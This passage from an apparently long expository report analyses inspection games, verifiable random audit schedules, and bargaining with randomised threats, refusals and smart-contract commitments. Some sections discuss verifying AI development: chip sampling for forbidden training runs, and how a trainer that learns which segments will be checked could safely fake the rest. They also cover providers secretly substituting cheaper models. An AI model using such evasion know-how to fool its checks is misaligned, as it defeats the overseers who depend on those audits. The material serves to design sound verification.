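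Without the commitment, the supplier was also indifferent between honesty and cheating, but it could not settle on honesty because the buyer would have responded by no longer checking. A committed buyer keeps checking even when it expects the supplier to be honest. The commitment also makes heavier fines useful to the buyer. If a supplier caught cheating loses 90, the buyer needs to check only slightly more than a tenth of deliveries, at an average cost of about 0.2.

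According to *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), various international safeguards systems use this principle. The paper's model adds false alarms, which make compliance less attractive. If 5% of full deliveries set off a false alarm, and the supplier loses 20 each time, it loses an average of 1 per full delivery. The buyer then has to catch at least 27.5% of short deliveries instead of 25%.

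### Two periods and one visit

Inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. Melvin Dresher analysed this problem for arms control in 1962, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extended his model. In each period, the inspector decides whether to use one of its remaining visits, while the inspectee decides whether to break the rule. The inspectee can see and count the visits. The inspector discovers a violation only if it visits in the same period, and discovery ends the game.

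The smallest interesting case has two periods, one visit, and one intended violation. If the violation succeeds, the inspectee's payoff is 1 and the inspector's is −1. If it is caught, a penalty factor of 1 means these payoffs are reversed. The table gives the inspector's payoffs for the choices in the first period.

| | Inspectee obeys first | Inspectee violates first |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits first | −1 | 1 |
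| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The top left entry is −1 because the inspector has used its only visit, so the inspectee can safely violate in the second period. The entry below it is 0 because the inspector still has a visit for the last period, which deters the inspectee. (Von Stengel's text prints the bottom right entry as 1, but his formulas require −1.)

In equilibrium the inspector visits first with probability 1/3, and the inspectee has two options to compare:

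- If it violates first, it gains 1 with probability 2/3 and loses 1 with probability 1/3, for an average of 1/3.
- If it obeys first, the inspector uses up its visit with probability 1/3, and the inspectee then gains 1 in the second period. Otherwise it gains nothing, so the average is again 1/3.

The value of the game to the inspector is therefore −1/3. The inspector is twice as likely to save its visit for the second period as to use it in the first, because a visit deters violations only until it is used.

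For *n* periods, *m* visits and penalty factor *b*, von Stengel defines *s*(*n*, *m*) as the sum of C(*n*, *i*) *b*^(*m* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *m*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. The inspector visits in the current period with probability *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*n*, *m*). With twelve months, four visits and a penalty factor of 1, the inspector visits in the first month with probability 29%, and an inspectee planning one violation expects to gain 0.42. Raising the penalty factor to 9 lowers that probability to 10% and the expected gain to 0.014.

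These odds don't depend on how many violations the inspectee plans or has already committed undetected, so the inspector can publish them without knowing either number. Von Stengel proves that the odds have this property only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the reward at stake.

The best odds also depend on what happens after a violator is caught. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) gives an example in which a firm has 20 loads of toxic waste and may dump one in a river each day for 20 days. Getting caught costs the firm 1 each time but doesn't end the game, and legal disposal costs 1/2 per load. An inspector with a single visit should use it on the first day with probability one half. At those odds, dumping a load costs the firm 1/2 on average, the same as disposing of it legally.

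### What commitment changes

The two-period game above is zero-sum, so the inspector would gain nothing by committing. Von Stengel then makes the game more realistic by assuming that a caught violation also hurts the inspector, since it means deterrence has failed. In the next table, the inspector loses 1/2 when a violation is caught, and the other payoffs are unchanged.

| | Without commitment | With commitment |
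|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visit in the first period | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of a violation in the first period | 2/3 | 0 |
| Chance of a violation in either period | 7/9 | 1/3 |
| Chance that the inspector catches a violation | 2/9 | 0 |
| Inspector's expected payoff | −2/3 | −1/3 |
| Inspectee's expected payoff | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Von Stengel proves that the pattern is general. The inspector commits to the same odds it would have used without commitment, and the inspectee's payoff doesn't change. But the inspectee now acts legally as long as any visits remain, so the inspector loses less. Once the visits run out, the inspectee violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it intended.

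One extension that von Stengel proposes would avoid this problem. A treaty could use a public randomisation device to fix an overall frequency of inspection instead of a number of visits. If the inspector tosses a fair coin in each period of the two-period game, it still makes one visit on average, but a violation in either period now has an expected payoff of 0. Slightly higher odds of inspection would deter violation altogether. The drawback is that the inspector needs the resources for two visits, which it will make a quarter of the time with a fair coin.

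### Public odds and hidden dates

An announced inspection policy deters only if the inspectee knows the odds of inspection but not the dates. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, show the effect of knowing the dates in a simulation. An online platform sends a regulator twelve reports, and the regulator audits four of them. When the platform knew which four, it told the truth in those and overstated its results by five percentage points in the other eight, and the regulator never caught it.

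Burnat and Davidson then kept the inspection odds public but hid the dates. They tested a platform that always overstated and one that guessed which four reports would be inspected and told the truth only in those. The regulator caught both in all 30 runs, but neither strategy was a hard test. Even the guessing platform escapes only if it picks exactly the four inspected reports, a 1 in 495 chance. A platform that overstated a single report would escape two times out of three, so the penalty would have to be large enough to deter it.

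Hiding the dates doesn't help if the audit is weak. In the same simulation, a platform could base its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The regulator's allowance for sampling error then grew from about three percentage points to almost ten, so the overstatement passed the audit. Requiring a minimum sample size prevented this.

An inspector can make its odds public and keep its visit dates hidden by combining a registered VRF key with a later beacon value, as in the earlier protocol for even odds. It first publishes a rule such as "visit if this month's draw is below 0.3". At the start of each month, it computes its draw from a new beacon value, and it publishes the proof when the month is over.

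The inspector could instead use one beacon value for the whole year. It would then know all its inspection dates in January, which makes travel easier to book, but a corrupt official could sell the entire calendar. Using a new value each month limits any one leak to that month's dates.

An auditor choosing which of last year's accounts to examine doesn't need to hide the draw, because the accounts are already closed. In a procedure NIST describes, the auditor publishes a statement of exactly how it will select, waits for a beacon value from a stated future time, and hashes the two together to get the seed for all its random choices. Adding a committed secret to the statement prevents even the beacon's operator from predicting the result. NIST warns that a selected item may turn out to be unavailable. The statement therefore has to specify how to choose a replacement, to rule out grinding.

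### What an inspectee learns by counting visits

Proofs of past draws reveal nothing about future draws unless the number of visits is fixed. If the inspector draws four of the twelve months in advance, then after the fourth visit the inspectee knows it is safe for the rest of the year. On average that leaves 1.6 safe months, and in a quarter of years three or more. If one team shares a quota among many firms and publishes every proof, each firm can work out how many visits remain in total.

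Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, found the same weakness in their method for checking that someone trained an AI model as claimed. The trainer commits to copies of the model saved during training, and a checker re-runs a fixed number of randomly chosen segments of the training. If the trainer learns the choices after each pass through the data, it may see the last chosen segment before training ends and can then safely fake the rest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing each segment independently with a fixed probability.

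Independent draws have the same benefit for visits. With a one in three chance each month, the inspector averages four visits a year, and a past visit doesn't make it safer to cheat the next month. The workload varies more, though. In about 7% of years the inspector makes seven or more visits, and in just under 1% it makes none.

A long gap between visits can also make the inspectee doubt that the inspector is still able to visit. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a firm judges whether its inspector has the capacity to audit by whether audits take place. Suppose a firm thinks its inspector is equally likely to have a one-third chance of visiting each month or to be unable to visit at all. After six months without a visit, the firm should put the chance that the inspector can still visit at 8%. If the inspector proves that each month's draw called for no visit, the estimate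 stays at 50%, because the draws account for the gap.

### When the inspector skips a visit

If the commitment works, the inspectee obeys and the inspector finds no violations. The inspector can then save money by skipping some of the visits that the random draws require, starting with the most distant sites. VRF proofs would expose each skipped visit.

But the inspectee has little reason to complain if inspections lapse, so the proofs should also go to someone the lapse would harm, such as the other members of a treaty or the company that pays the inspector.

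An inspector can also do its inspections carelessly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor that inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. Its chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three. If it spotted faults in inspected controls only 40% of the time, these figures would fall to 16% and 41%. A verifiable draw proves which eight controls the auditor had to inspect, but not how well it inspected them.

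The temptation to skip an inspection is greater when the inspection can lead to a reward. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies users who cannot see whether an AI provider ran an expensive model or substituted a cheap one. In one example, the expensive model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the user, the cheap one costs nothing and is worth nothing, and an inspection that reveals which model ran costs the user 1. A user who always inspects and pays 1 for the expensive model therefore spends 2 to get something worth 2, and gains nothing.

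Suppose the user instead commits to inspecting with probability 1% and paying 100 if it finds the expensive model. The provider still expects 1, the inspection costs only 0.01 on average, and the user keeps 0.99. A probability of 0.1% and a payment of 1,000 would be slightly better for the user, and further changes in the same direction would always help a little more, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical because the payments are enormous. They also study users who cannot commit to the odds, since that commitment can be hard to enforce. Whenever the draw calls for an inspection, the user in this example owes 101 (the payment plus the cost of inspecting) and would prefer to report that the draw did not call for one. A VRF proof would expose the lie, and a deposit of more than 101 would remove the incentive to skip the inspection openly.

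### Audits in Chile and patrols in Los Angeles

*Why Me?* (Hevia Angulo and Gómez, 2020) presents the University of Chile's public randomness service. A thesis at the same university, *Achieving transparency in public decision making processes via verifiable Randomness*, describes a working prototype built with the Comptroller General, Chile's main public audit agency. The software makes a random selection and produces data that a second program can use to check it. Another layer protects any private information that the selection uses.

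NIST outlines a related design, prompted by a project of the Chilean beacon, for choosing which officials to audit. Each official's chance should be proportional to a risk score, calculated from private facts such as salary and years in the post. The design works as follows:

1. The agency publishes a sealed commitment to every official's data.
2. It proves in zero knowledge that it calculated each score by the stated formula, that the scores add up to 1 and that no name appears twice.
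3. It lays the scores end to end on a line from 0 to 1.
4. A later beacon value picks a point on the line, and the agency audits the official whose stretch contains it.
5. It proves in zero knowledge that this was the right official.

For example, with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a beacon value of 0.61 selects the second official. The public can confirm that the agency followed its formula without learning anyone's salary. The proofs don't show that the salaries and dates the agency entered were accurate, so someone still has to check those against the records.

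Many random security schedules work without cryptographic proof. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program that randomises its road checkpoints and dog patrols. ARMOR models the airport as a leader and assumes that attackers watch the patrols before they act, so the commitment depends on what they observe. An attacker who watches a checkpoint for 100 days can estimate a rate near 50% only to within about ten percentage points. This imprecision matters less in the many security games where, as noted earlier, the defender's best commitment is also its equilibrium strategy.

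Passengers and drivers may instead suspect that a supposedly random search was aimed at them. NIST suggests that a randomness beacon could let them confirm that the selection was random.

### Random inspection of AI development

Random checks could also help enforce agreements about AI. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system of random checks to detect large training runs that break agreed rules. Specialised AI chips would record a fingerprint of the model in their memory at random times, on average once every ten days. The times must be unpredictable, because a developer that knew them could swap in a harmless model just beforehand. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of each owner's chips and compare the fingerprints with the training records the owner supplied.

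The number of chips inspectors must sample depends on what share of the owner's chips the forbidden run would use. Training a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, over a year takes about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the owner has 1,000 such chips, a randomly chosen one has slightly less than a 1% chance of carrying evidence of the run. Inspectors would have to examine 243 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end.

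Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit projected in 2023 that catching a run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations, anywhere in a world with ten million chips three times as fast as the H100, would take about 232,000 samples a year, or 2.3% of the chips. If each inspector handled 1,000 chips, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number of samples needed to catch the same run grows with both the number and the speed of the chips, and doubling both would roughly quadruple it.

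Shavit's plan doesn't specify how to make the sampling verifiable, but rivals may well want to verify it. A government might suspect foreign inspectors of choosing the data centres they most want to spy on. If a beacon value determined the selection, both sides could confirm that nobody had manipulated it.

Random selection from a list cannot find chips that are not on it. Shavit therefore also wants to track chips from the factory onwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers using separate inspections, satellite images and open-source intelligence to look for undeclared data centres, and notes that training spread over many small sites would be harder to find. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that don't work yet.

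Nguyen and colleagues have applied random checks to individual models. If a trainer fakes a share *s* of a training run, the chance that *k* randomly chosen segments all miss the fakery is at most (1 − *s*)^*k*. Ten segments should catch at least 65% of runs in which a tenth is fake, and 29 segments should catch 95%. In experiments with ten segments, they caught between 51% and 69%, depending on the type of model. The shortfall was mostly due to chance in the draws, but one faked run passed because the only suspicious segment drawn was mostly genuine. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern language model.

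Sampling works poorly against small changes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) considers a checker that compares randomly chosen blocks of a compressed language model with what they should contain. A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. To have a 95% chance of finding a change, the checker needs to examine about three million blocks if an attacker has altered one in a million, and 95% of all the blocks if the attacker has altered only one.

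Some random checks don't need a verifiable draw. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that lets a client verify randomly chosen parts of the work an AI provider did for it. The client can choose those parts with its own private random numbers, since it would only harm itself by choosing badly. A verifiable draw is useful when the provider wants to know that the client chose fairly, or when other people rely on the result.

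## Bargaining with probabilistic threats and refusals

In bargaining, a party may randomise because its only threat is much larger than it needs. Suppose two companies' agents share a data link, and one wants the other to stop copying its price lists but can only threaten to cut the link. The target gains 10 from copying and would lose 100 if the link were cut. If the threatener cuts the link with probability π whenever it detects copying, the target expects 10 − 100π from copying, so any probability above 10% deters it.

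### Why a smaller threat can be better

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explains when it is worth scaling a threat down like this. Someone who makes a promise has to give something up when it works, whereas someone who makes a threat has to do so when it fails. The size of a threat wouldn't matter if threats never failed, but they can fail because the threatener may have misjudged the target, the message may not arrive, or the target may be unable to comply.

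Suppose the threat fails 15% of the time for such reasons. The threatener gains 10 if the copying ends, and it too loses 100 if it cuts the link. Threatening to cut the link for certain has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, which is worse than making no threat. If it instead threatens an 11% chance of cutting the link, its expected loss when deterrence fails drops from 100 to 11, and its expected payoff rises to 6.85. Any probability between 10% and about 57% is large enough to deter and gives the threatener a positive expected payoff, which is higher for lower probabilities in that range.

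This assumes that the threat fails equally often at every probability above 10%. Schelling compares it to a world with two kinds of burglar, those who steal for money, and those who steal for fun and ignore any threat. If burglars instead vary gradually in how much risk they will accept, a higher probability deters more of them, and the best probability may be well above the minimum.

A threat can also be carried out by accident, which is another reason to keep it small. For example, a dog that is quick to bite trespassers may bite other visitors too.

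Randomising lets an agent scale down a sanction that it can't divide. An 11% chance of losing 100 has the same expected cost as a certain fine of 11. Agents with deposits in a smart contract can often set a fine of any size, so they need randomised threats mainly when the sanction is all or nothing, such as cutting a link or ending a partnership.

### Leaving the outcome to chance

Randomising lowers the average loss from making a threat, but a threatener who draws "cut the link" still loses the full 100. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes this as a built-in implausibility of threats. A deposit backing the 11% threat must therefore exceed 100, just as it would for a certain threat.

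Schelling's solution is to make the threat credible by letting something outside the threatener's control determine whether the punishment happens. Saying "I may punish you" is usually weak because it admits that the speaker is still free to choose. In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who accelerates to a dangerous speed and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The speed creates a real risk of a crash without the driver having to choose one. Schelling thought limited wars between nuclear powers worked similarly, because each such war raised the chance of a larger war that nobody had decided to start.

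Such threats are imprecise. Schelling notes that a government has to do something that makes events harder to control if it wants to raise the risk of war; it can't just announce an increase from 2% to 7%. Its opponent can only guess the new odds, and surviving one crisis reveals little about them.

A smart contract could make the odds exact. If it controls the data link, it can read a beacon value after the deadline and cut the link if the value is below 0.11. Both sides can check the rule in advance, and nobody has to create any other danger. But the threatener must not be able to quietly restore the link afterwards.

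### Threats that nobody expects to carry out

A threat can also shift the terms of a deal that both sides expect to reach. In Nash's variable-threat model of 1953, each player first commits to a threat, which may be a mixed strategy, and then makes a demand. If the demands are compatible, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they must carry out their threats.

Suppose the players can share a total of *S* in any proportion, and their threats would leave them with *d*₁ and *d*₂. Nash's solution gives player 1

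(*S* + *d*₁ − *d*₂) ÷ 2,

and player 2 the rest. If *S* is 100 and the threats would leave the players with 20 and 10, they split the total 55 to 45. If player 1 can find a threat that would leave them with 5 and −25, the split becomes 65 to 35. This threat would hurt player 1 more than the old one, but it would hurt player 2 more still.

Only the difference between *d*₁ and *d*₂ affects the split, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game. As in matching pennies, the best threat may be a mixture. The model assumes that both players know all the payoffs and are bound to their threats. If player 1 were not bound, player 2 could ignore a threat that player 1 would prefer not to carry out.

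### Combining a threat with a promise

Schelling describes a game in which a player gains by attaching odds to a combined threat and promise. Column moves first, and Row can announce beforehand how it will reply. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays i | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Row plays ii | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

No pure commitment gives Row more than 2. If Row commits to playing ii with a fixed probability whatever Column does, Column prefers I as long as that probability is below 60%. Row can therefore get almost 2.6, leaving Column with about 1.6.

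Row can do even better if its odds depend on Column's move. It threatens to play i for certain if Column plays II, and promises to play i a little over a quarter of the time if Column plays I. Column then barely prefers I, and Row gets almost 2.75 while Column gets about 1. As in the loan game, the player who sets the odds leaves the other only slightly better off accepting than refusing.

### Lotteries over things that cannot be divided

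A lottery can also scale down a promise. Suppose one agent wants help that it values at 40, and the other agent would lose 25 by helping. The only reward the first agent can offer is exclusive use of a machine for a week, which it values at 80 and the helper values at 100. The first agent would lose more by giving up the whole week than it would gain from the help, so no pure agreement benefits both. If it promises the week with probability 30%, the helper expects a reward of 30 for work that loses it 25, and the first agent expects to give up 24 for help worth 40.

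In the same way, two agents with equal claims to one prize can toss a coin for it. Schelling also mentions military drafts, which can select a few people by lottery for long service instead of requiring short service from everyone.

These examples assume that both sides judge a lottery by its expected payoff. A helper that cannot risk working for nothing might refuse the 30% chance. The draw also has to bind the loser, so a smart contract could hold the prize until a beacon value determines who gets it.

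### Refusing an unfair offer some of the time

In the ultimatum game, a proposer proposes how to divide a sum, here 12 units, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder that accepts anything invites an offer of 1. One that refuses everything below 6 gives the proposer a good reason to offer 6, but gets nothing if the proposer believes 5 is fair and offers that.

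*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggests a compromise in which an agent accepts an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In Yudkowsky's example, the fair outcome is 12 each and failure to agree gives 8 each. An agent should refuse a deal of 11 for itself and 13 for the other side, because accepting would reward the other side for demanding more. It can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side.

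Random refusal turns any low offer into a deal of this kind. If the responder accepts an offer of 5 with probability just under 6/7, the proposer expects just under 7 × 6/7, or 6, and gains nothing by asking for 7. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, gives a formula for dividing $10. For 12 units, it would accept an offer *q* below 6 with probability

(6 ÷ (12 − *q*))^1.01.

Without the exponent, the proposer would expect exactly 6 from every low offer. The exponent makes it expect slightly less as its offer falls.

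| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 85.6% | 5.99 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 74.8% | 5.98 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 66.4% | 5.98 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 54.2% | 5.96 | 0.54 |

People refuse low offers more often than this. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in splitting $10 in which responders accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers and 20% of $1 offers. A proposer who offered $1 would have averaged $1.80. People who scored well on a test of careful reasoning accepted 92% of $4 offers. They refused too rarely to make an even split the most profitable offer, since a proposer facing them would have averaged $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5.

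### Why the refusal needs a commitment

Once the proposer has offered 5, the responder gets 5 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so if its draw comes up "refuse", it would rather ignore the draw. A proposer that foresees this will offer 1. The responder has to bind itself to its acceptance odds before the offer, which makes it the leader even though it moves second.

The responder could publish its table of odds and use the VRF protocol described earlier, as long as the draw comes after the offer. A proposer that knew the draw was 0.4 would offer 1, since the responder accepts that offer for any draw below 0.542. A smart contract that holds the 12 units could carry out the result. Otherwise, the responder needs to post a deposit larger than any offer it might have to refuse.

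A refusal also has to end the negotiation. If the proposer could repeat its offer of 5 once after a refusal, and the responder made a new draw, the proposer would get a deal about 98% of the time and expect 6.85. Keeping the same draw wouldn't solve this, because the proposer could start at 1 and raise its offer until the responder accepted.

Yudkowsky argues that some agents would not need a commitment device. Causal decision theory, the standard account, judges an action by what it causes, so it recommends accepting any positive offer. Logical decision theory, as he calls it, also counts how the responder's way of reasoning affects a proposer that predicts it. A responder that follows this theory refuses some low offers because that policy leads to better offers. The argument requires each side to be able to predict the other's reasoning, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody had formally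 derived his proposed equilibrium from basic principles.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried the method in a real pay negotiation. He told his boss that he would stay with probability 100% if he got the top performance rating, 90% if he got an average one, and 70% if he got a below-average one. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. His boss never saw the roll. The employee had offered to hash a random seed in advance, but his employer thought it unnecessary.

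### When ideas of fairness differ

Suppose the proposer did more of the work and sincerely thinks it should get 7, so it offers 5 to a responder that thinks 6 is fair. Under the random rule they still agree about 86% of the time, whereas a responder that always refused offers it considered unfair would get nothing. Small disagreements rarely prevent a deal. If the proposer offers 5.9, the chance of a deal is over 98%.

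In the discussion of the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. The proposer would get 6 and the responder 5, for a total of 11, compared with an expected 10.3 or so under random refusal. The agents could get these amounts on average by agreeing to split the 12 units 6.55 to 5.45 and letting a random draw cancel the deal one time in twelve.

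The drawback is that neither side's own payoff depends on how much it thinks the other deserves. A spiteful proposer could therefore insist that the responder deserves nothing without lowering its own payoff. Under Yudkowsky's rule, each unfair demand slightly lowers the proposer's expected payoff. *Cooperative Oracles* develops his idea for games with several players, each with its own set of outcomes it considers fair.

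None of these rules determines what is fair. A responder could use the same kind of curve to demand 11 of the 12 units, accepting lower offers just rarely enough that the proposer never expects more than 1. A proposer that simply responds to those odds will offer 11, so it needs a rule of its own. Yudkowsky suggests that a proposer dividing $10 with a robot that refuses anything below $9 should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. The robot then expects less than the $5 it could have had from an even split. When both sides follow such rules, neither gains by exaggerating its claim, but two sincere agents with very different standards of fairness will often fail to agree.

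### Commitments that collide

In the cases so far, one side commits and the other responds. If both commit at once to demands that add up to more than the total, they reach no deal. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford modelled bargainers who each try to commit and only afterwards learn how costly it would be to back down. He showed that they may fail to agree even if both know how much there is to divide.

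In a simplified version, two agents divide 10 units. Each can stay flexible or try to commit to demanding 8, and each attempt works half the time. Two flexible agents take 5 each, a flexible agent concedes 8 to a committed one, and two committed agents get nothing.

- If the other agent stays flexible, trying to commit yields an average of 6.5, compared with 5 for staying flexible.
- If the other agent tries to commit, trying to commit yields 3.75, compared with 3.5 for staying flexible.

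Both therefore try. They fail to agree a quarter of the time, and each averages 3.75 instead of 5.

Making the commitments perfectly reliable doesn't solve the problem if the agents still move at the same time. In some equilibria only one agent commits, but in another each commits 60% of the time. Both agents then get nothing in 36% of negotiations, and their average payoff is 3.2 each.

If each agent can see what the other has committed to, whichever commits second will give way, so both have a reason to commit first. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* notes that a proposer could answer a published refusal curve by saying that it had already locked in a low offer. The curve can then no longer change the offer, and the responder only risks losing the deal by following it.

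Yudkowsky proposes that the responder treat a locked-in offer like any other. If the proposer has irrevocably offered 1 unit out of 12, the responder still accepts with probability 54.2%, so the proposer expects less than 6. This removes the advantage of committing first, but only against proposers that check the responder's policy beforehand. A proposer that commits without checking can't be deterred, and both sides are then worse off on average.

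### Contracts that take the other side's surplus

Smart contracts make it easier to commit to a reply that depends on the other side's commitment. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model a contract as a public decision to remove some of its owner's later options. When two players have contracts, the player who deploys first can specify a different reply to each contract the other might choose. Deploying first is never a disadvantage in their model, because a player can always deploy an empty contract. The model covers finite games with pure strategies, public contracts and a fixed order of deployment.

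*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how such contracts allow extortion. One player has a coin, and the other can trigger a disaster that destroys both players. Without a commitment, the threat is empty and the first player keeps the coin. But the first player gives up the coin if a contract will otherwise trigger the disaster automatically.

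Randomised threats make extortion less risky for the extorter, for the reasons Schelling gave, but they also reduce the target's losses from resisting. Suppose the agent with the data link demands a payment of 10 and threatens to cut the link if the target refuses, in which case each side would again lose 100. If the target pays 90% of the time, the extorter expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, so the threat isn't worth making. If the extorter threatens only an 11% chance of cutting the link, the target has to refuse about half the time to make the threat unprofitable, but it loses 11 on average when it refuses, only 1 more than if it paid. Refusing at random works as a defence only if carrying out the threat hurts the extorter and the extorter knows the target's policy before committing.

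An attack can also unite several parties against another. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example with two identical items and three bidders, who value an item at 8, 9 and 10 and know each other's values. Normally the top two each pay just over 8 and gain about 1 and 2.

The top bidder can instead deploy a contract that bids almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less, and bids just over 8 otherwise. If they comply, the top bidder gets one item nearly free, and the auction's random tie-break decides which of them gets the other item. The middle bidder's expected payoff rises from 1 to 4.5, and the lowest bidder's rises from 0 to 4. All three bidders gain, while the seller loses almost all its revenue.

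The attack works only if the bidders' values are fairly close together. If they valued the item at 4, 9 and 10, the middle bidder would gain 5 in the ordinary auction and would refuse the lottery. Landis and Schwartzbach find that with many bidders and uniformly distributed values, the attack very probably works if bidders outnumber items by less than 53%. The bidders must also trust the tie-break, which the seller controls, and the seller is the only party that loses from the attack.

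### Testing for resilience

One defence is to choose rules under which equilibrium payoffs stay the same even if players commit by deploying contracts, in any order. Landis and Schwartzbach call such games Stackelberg resilient. They prove that a game resilient when several players can commit is also resilient when fewer can. A fast algorithm can test for resilience when there are two players who see every move, but the problem is NP-hard in general for three or more players.

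Escrow services, which hold a buyer's payment until delivery, can have similar rules but differ in how well they resist threats. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) compare two such services in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*. In one, the seller can threaten to send nothing unless the buyer commits to disputing a genuine delivery, and that dispute costs the buyer its deposit. The other uses an arbiter that sometimes makes mistakes, so the seller has no reason to force a false dispute that might cost it the payment.

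### Commitments that depend on each other

Another defence removes the advantage of moving first. In a commitment game, all players submit devices at the same time, and each device can respond to the others, as CliqueBot does. A device might accept an even split if the other side's device does the same, and punish the other side if not.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this approach to players with private information. It adapts an example in which two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Suppose a war would reduce each country's payoff by 0.1, country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2's army is strong.

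Country 1 can offer 0.7 of the territory, which even a strong opponent would accept, and keep 0.3. It can also offer 0.2, which only a weak opponent would accept. The low offer gives country 1 an average payoff of 0.66, so it makes that offer and goes to war 20% of the time. If a strong country 2 could prove its strength, both countries would prefer a split that gives country 2 0.8 and country 1 0.2 to war.

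But inspectors who assess country 2's army would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 2 therefore keeps them out, and the war happens even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

A conditional device solves this problem by disclosing the information only if the other side's device will agree to the split and not exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. These include outcomes for which no achievable alternative is better for everyone. A zero-knowledge proof might be enough if the evidence of strength could be separated from the weak point.

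The theorem requires true disclosures, binding devices and a trustworthy random signal that all players can use. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a shared natural source of randomness could replace a trusted third party. In the basic version, each device recognises only the exact devices it expects, so a trivial difference in code would trigger punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs that can cooperate with differently written ones, but the resulting equilibrium is slightly weaker.

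The players still have to choose matching devices. A device that demands 7 of 12 units and one that demands 6 will punish each other, even though either a 7–5 or a 6–6 split could be an equilibrium.

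## Shared randomness and the choice among equilibria

Two agents that could live with several different agreements still have to settle on the same one. The game of Chicken shows the problem on a small scale. Two vehicles approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, and each can yield or dare. If both yield, they squeeze past each other slowly. If only one yields, the other crosses at full speed, and if neither does, they crash. Hubáček and Yeo (2026), in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, use these payoffs, with player 1's first:

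| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. The game therefore has two pure Nash equilibria, in which one player dares and the other yields, and each player prefers the one in which it dares. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player yields with probability two thirds. Each then has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67, whether it yields or dares, and both dare and crash one time in nine.

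### Public and private signals

Suppose a public coin toss decides who dares. If one player follows the coin, the other does best to follow it too, so they never crash. Each gets an average payoff of 4.5, slightly less than if they mixed independently, because they also never both yield.

No public signal, even one from a perfect randomness beacon, can give both players more than 4.67. Once both have seen the signal, they still face the original game, so they must play one of its Nash equilibria. Their expected payoffs are therefore an average of the payoffs in those equilibria. The two players' payoffs add up to 9 in the pure equilibria and 9.33 in the mixed one, so no average can give both players more than half of 9.33.

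A public coin is much more useful when the players cannot both do well at once. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give an example in which a player wins a single item by insisting while the other yields. The winner receives 3 and the other player receives 2, but both receive 0 if they both insist or both yield. Independent mixing gives each player only 1.2 on average, while a fair coin to decide who wins gives each 2.5.

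In Chicken, a trusted adviser that speaks to each player privately can do better than any public signal. Half the time it tells both players to yield. Otherwise it flips a fair coin to decide which player to tell to dare, and tells the other to yield. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, so daring is its best response. A player told to yield knows only that the other will yield with probability two thirds. Yielding and daring then both give it an expected payoff of 4.67, so it has no reason to disobey. Each player averages 5.25, the most that a correlated equilibrium can give both.

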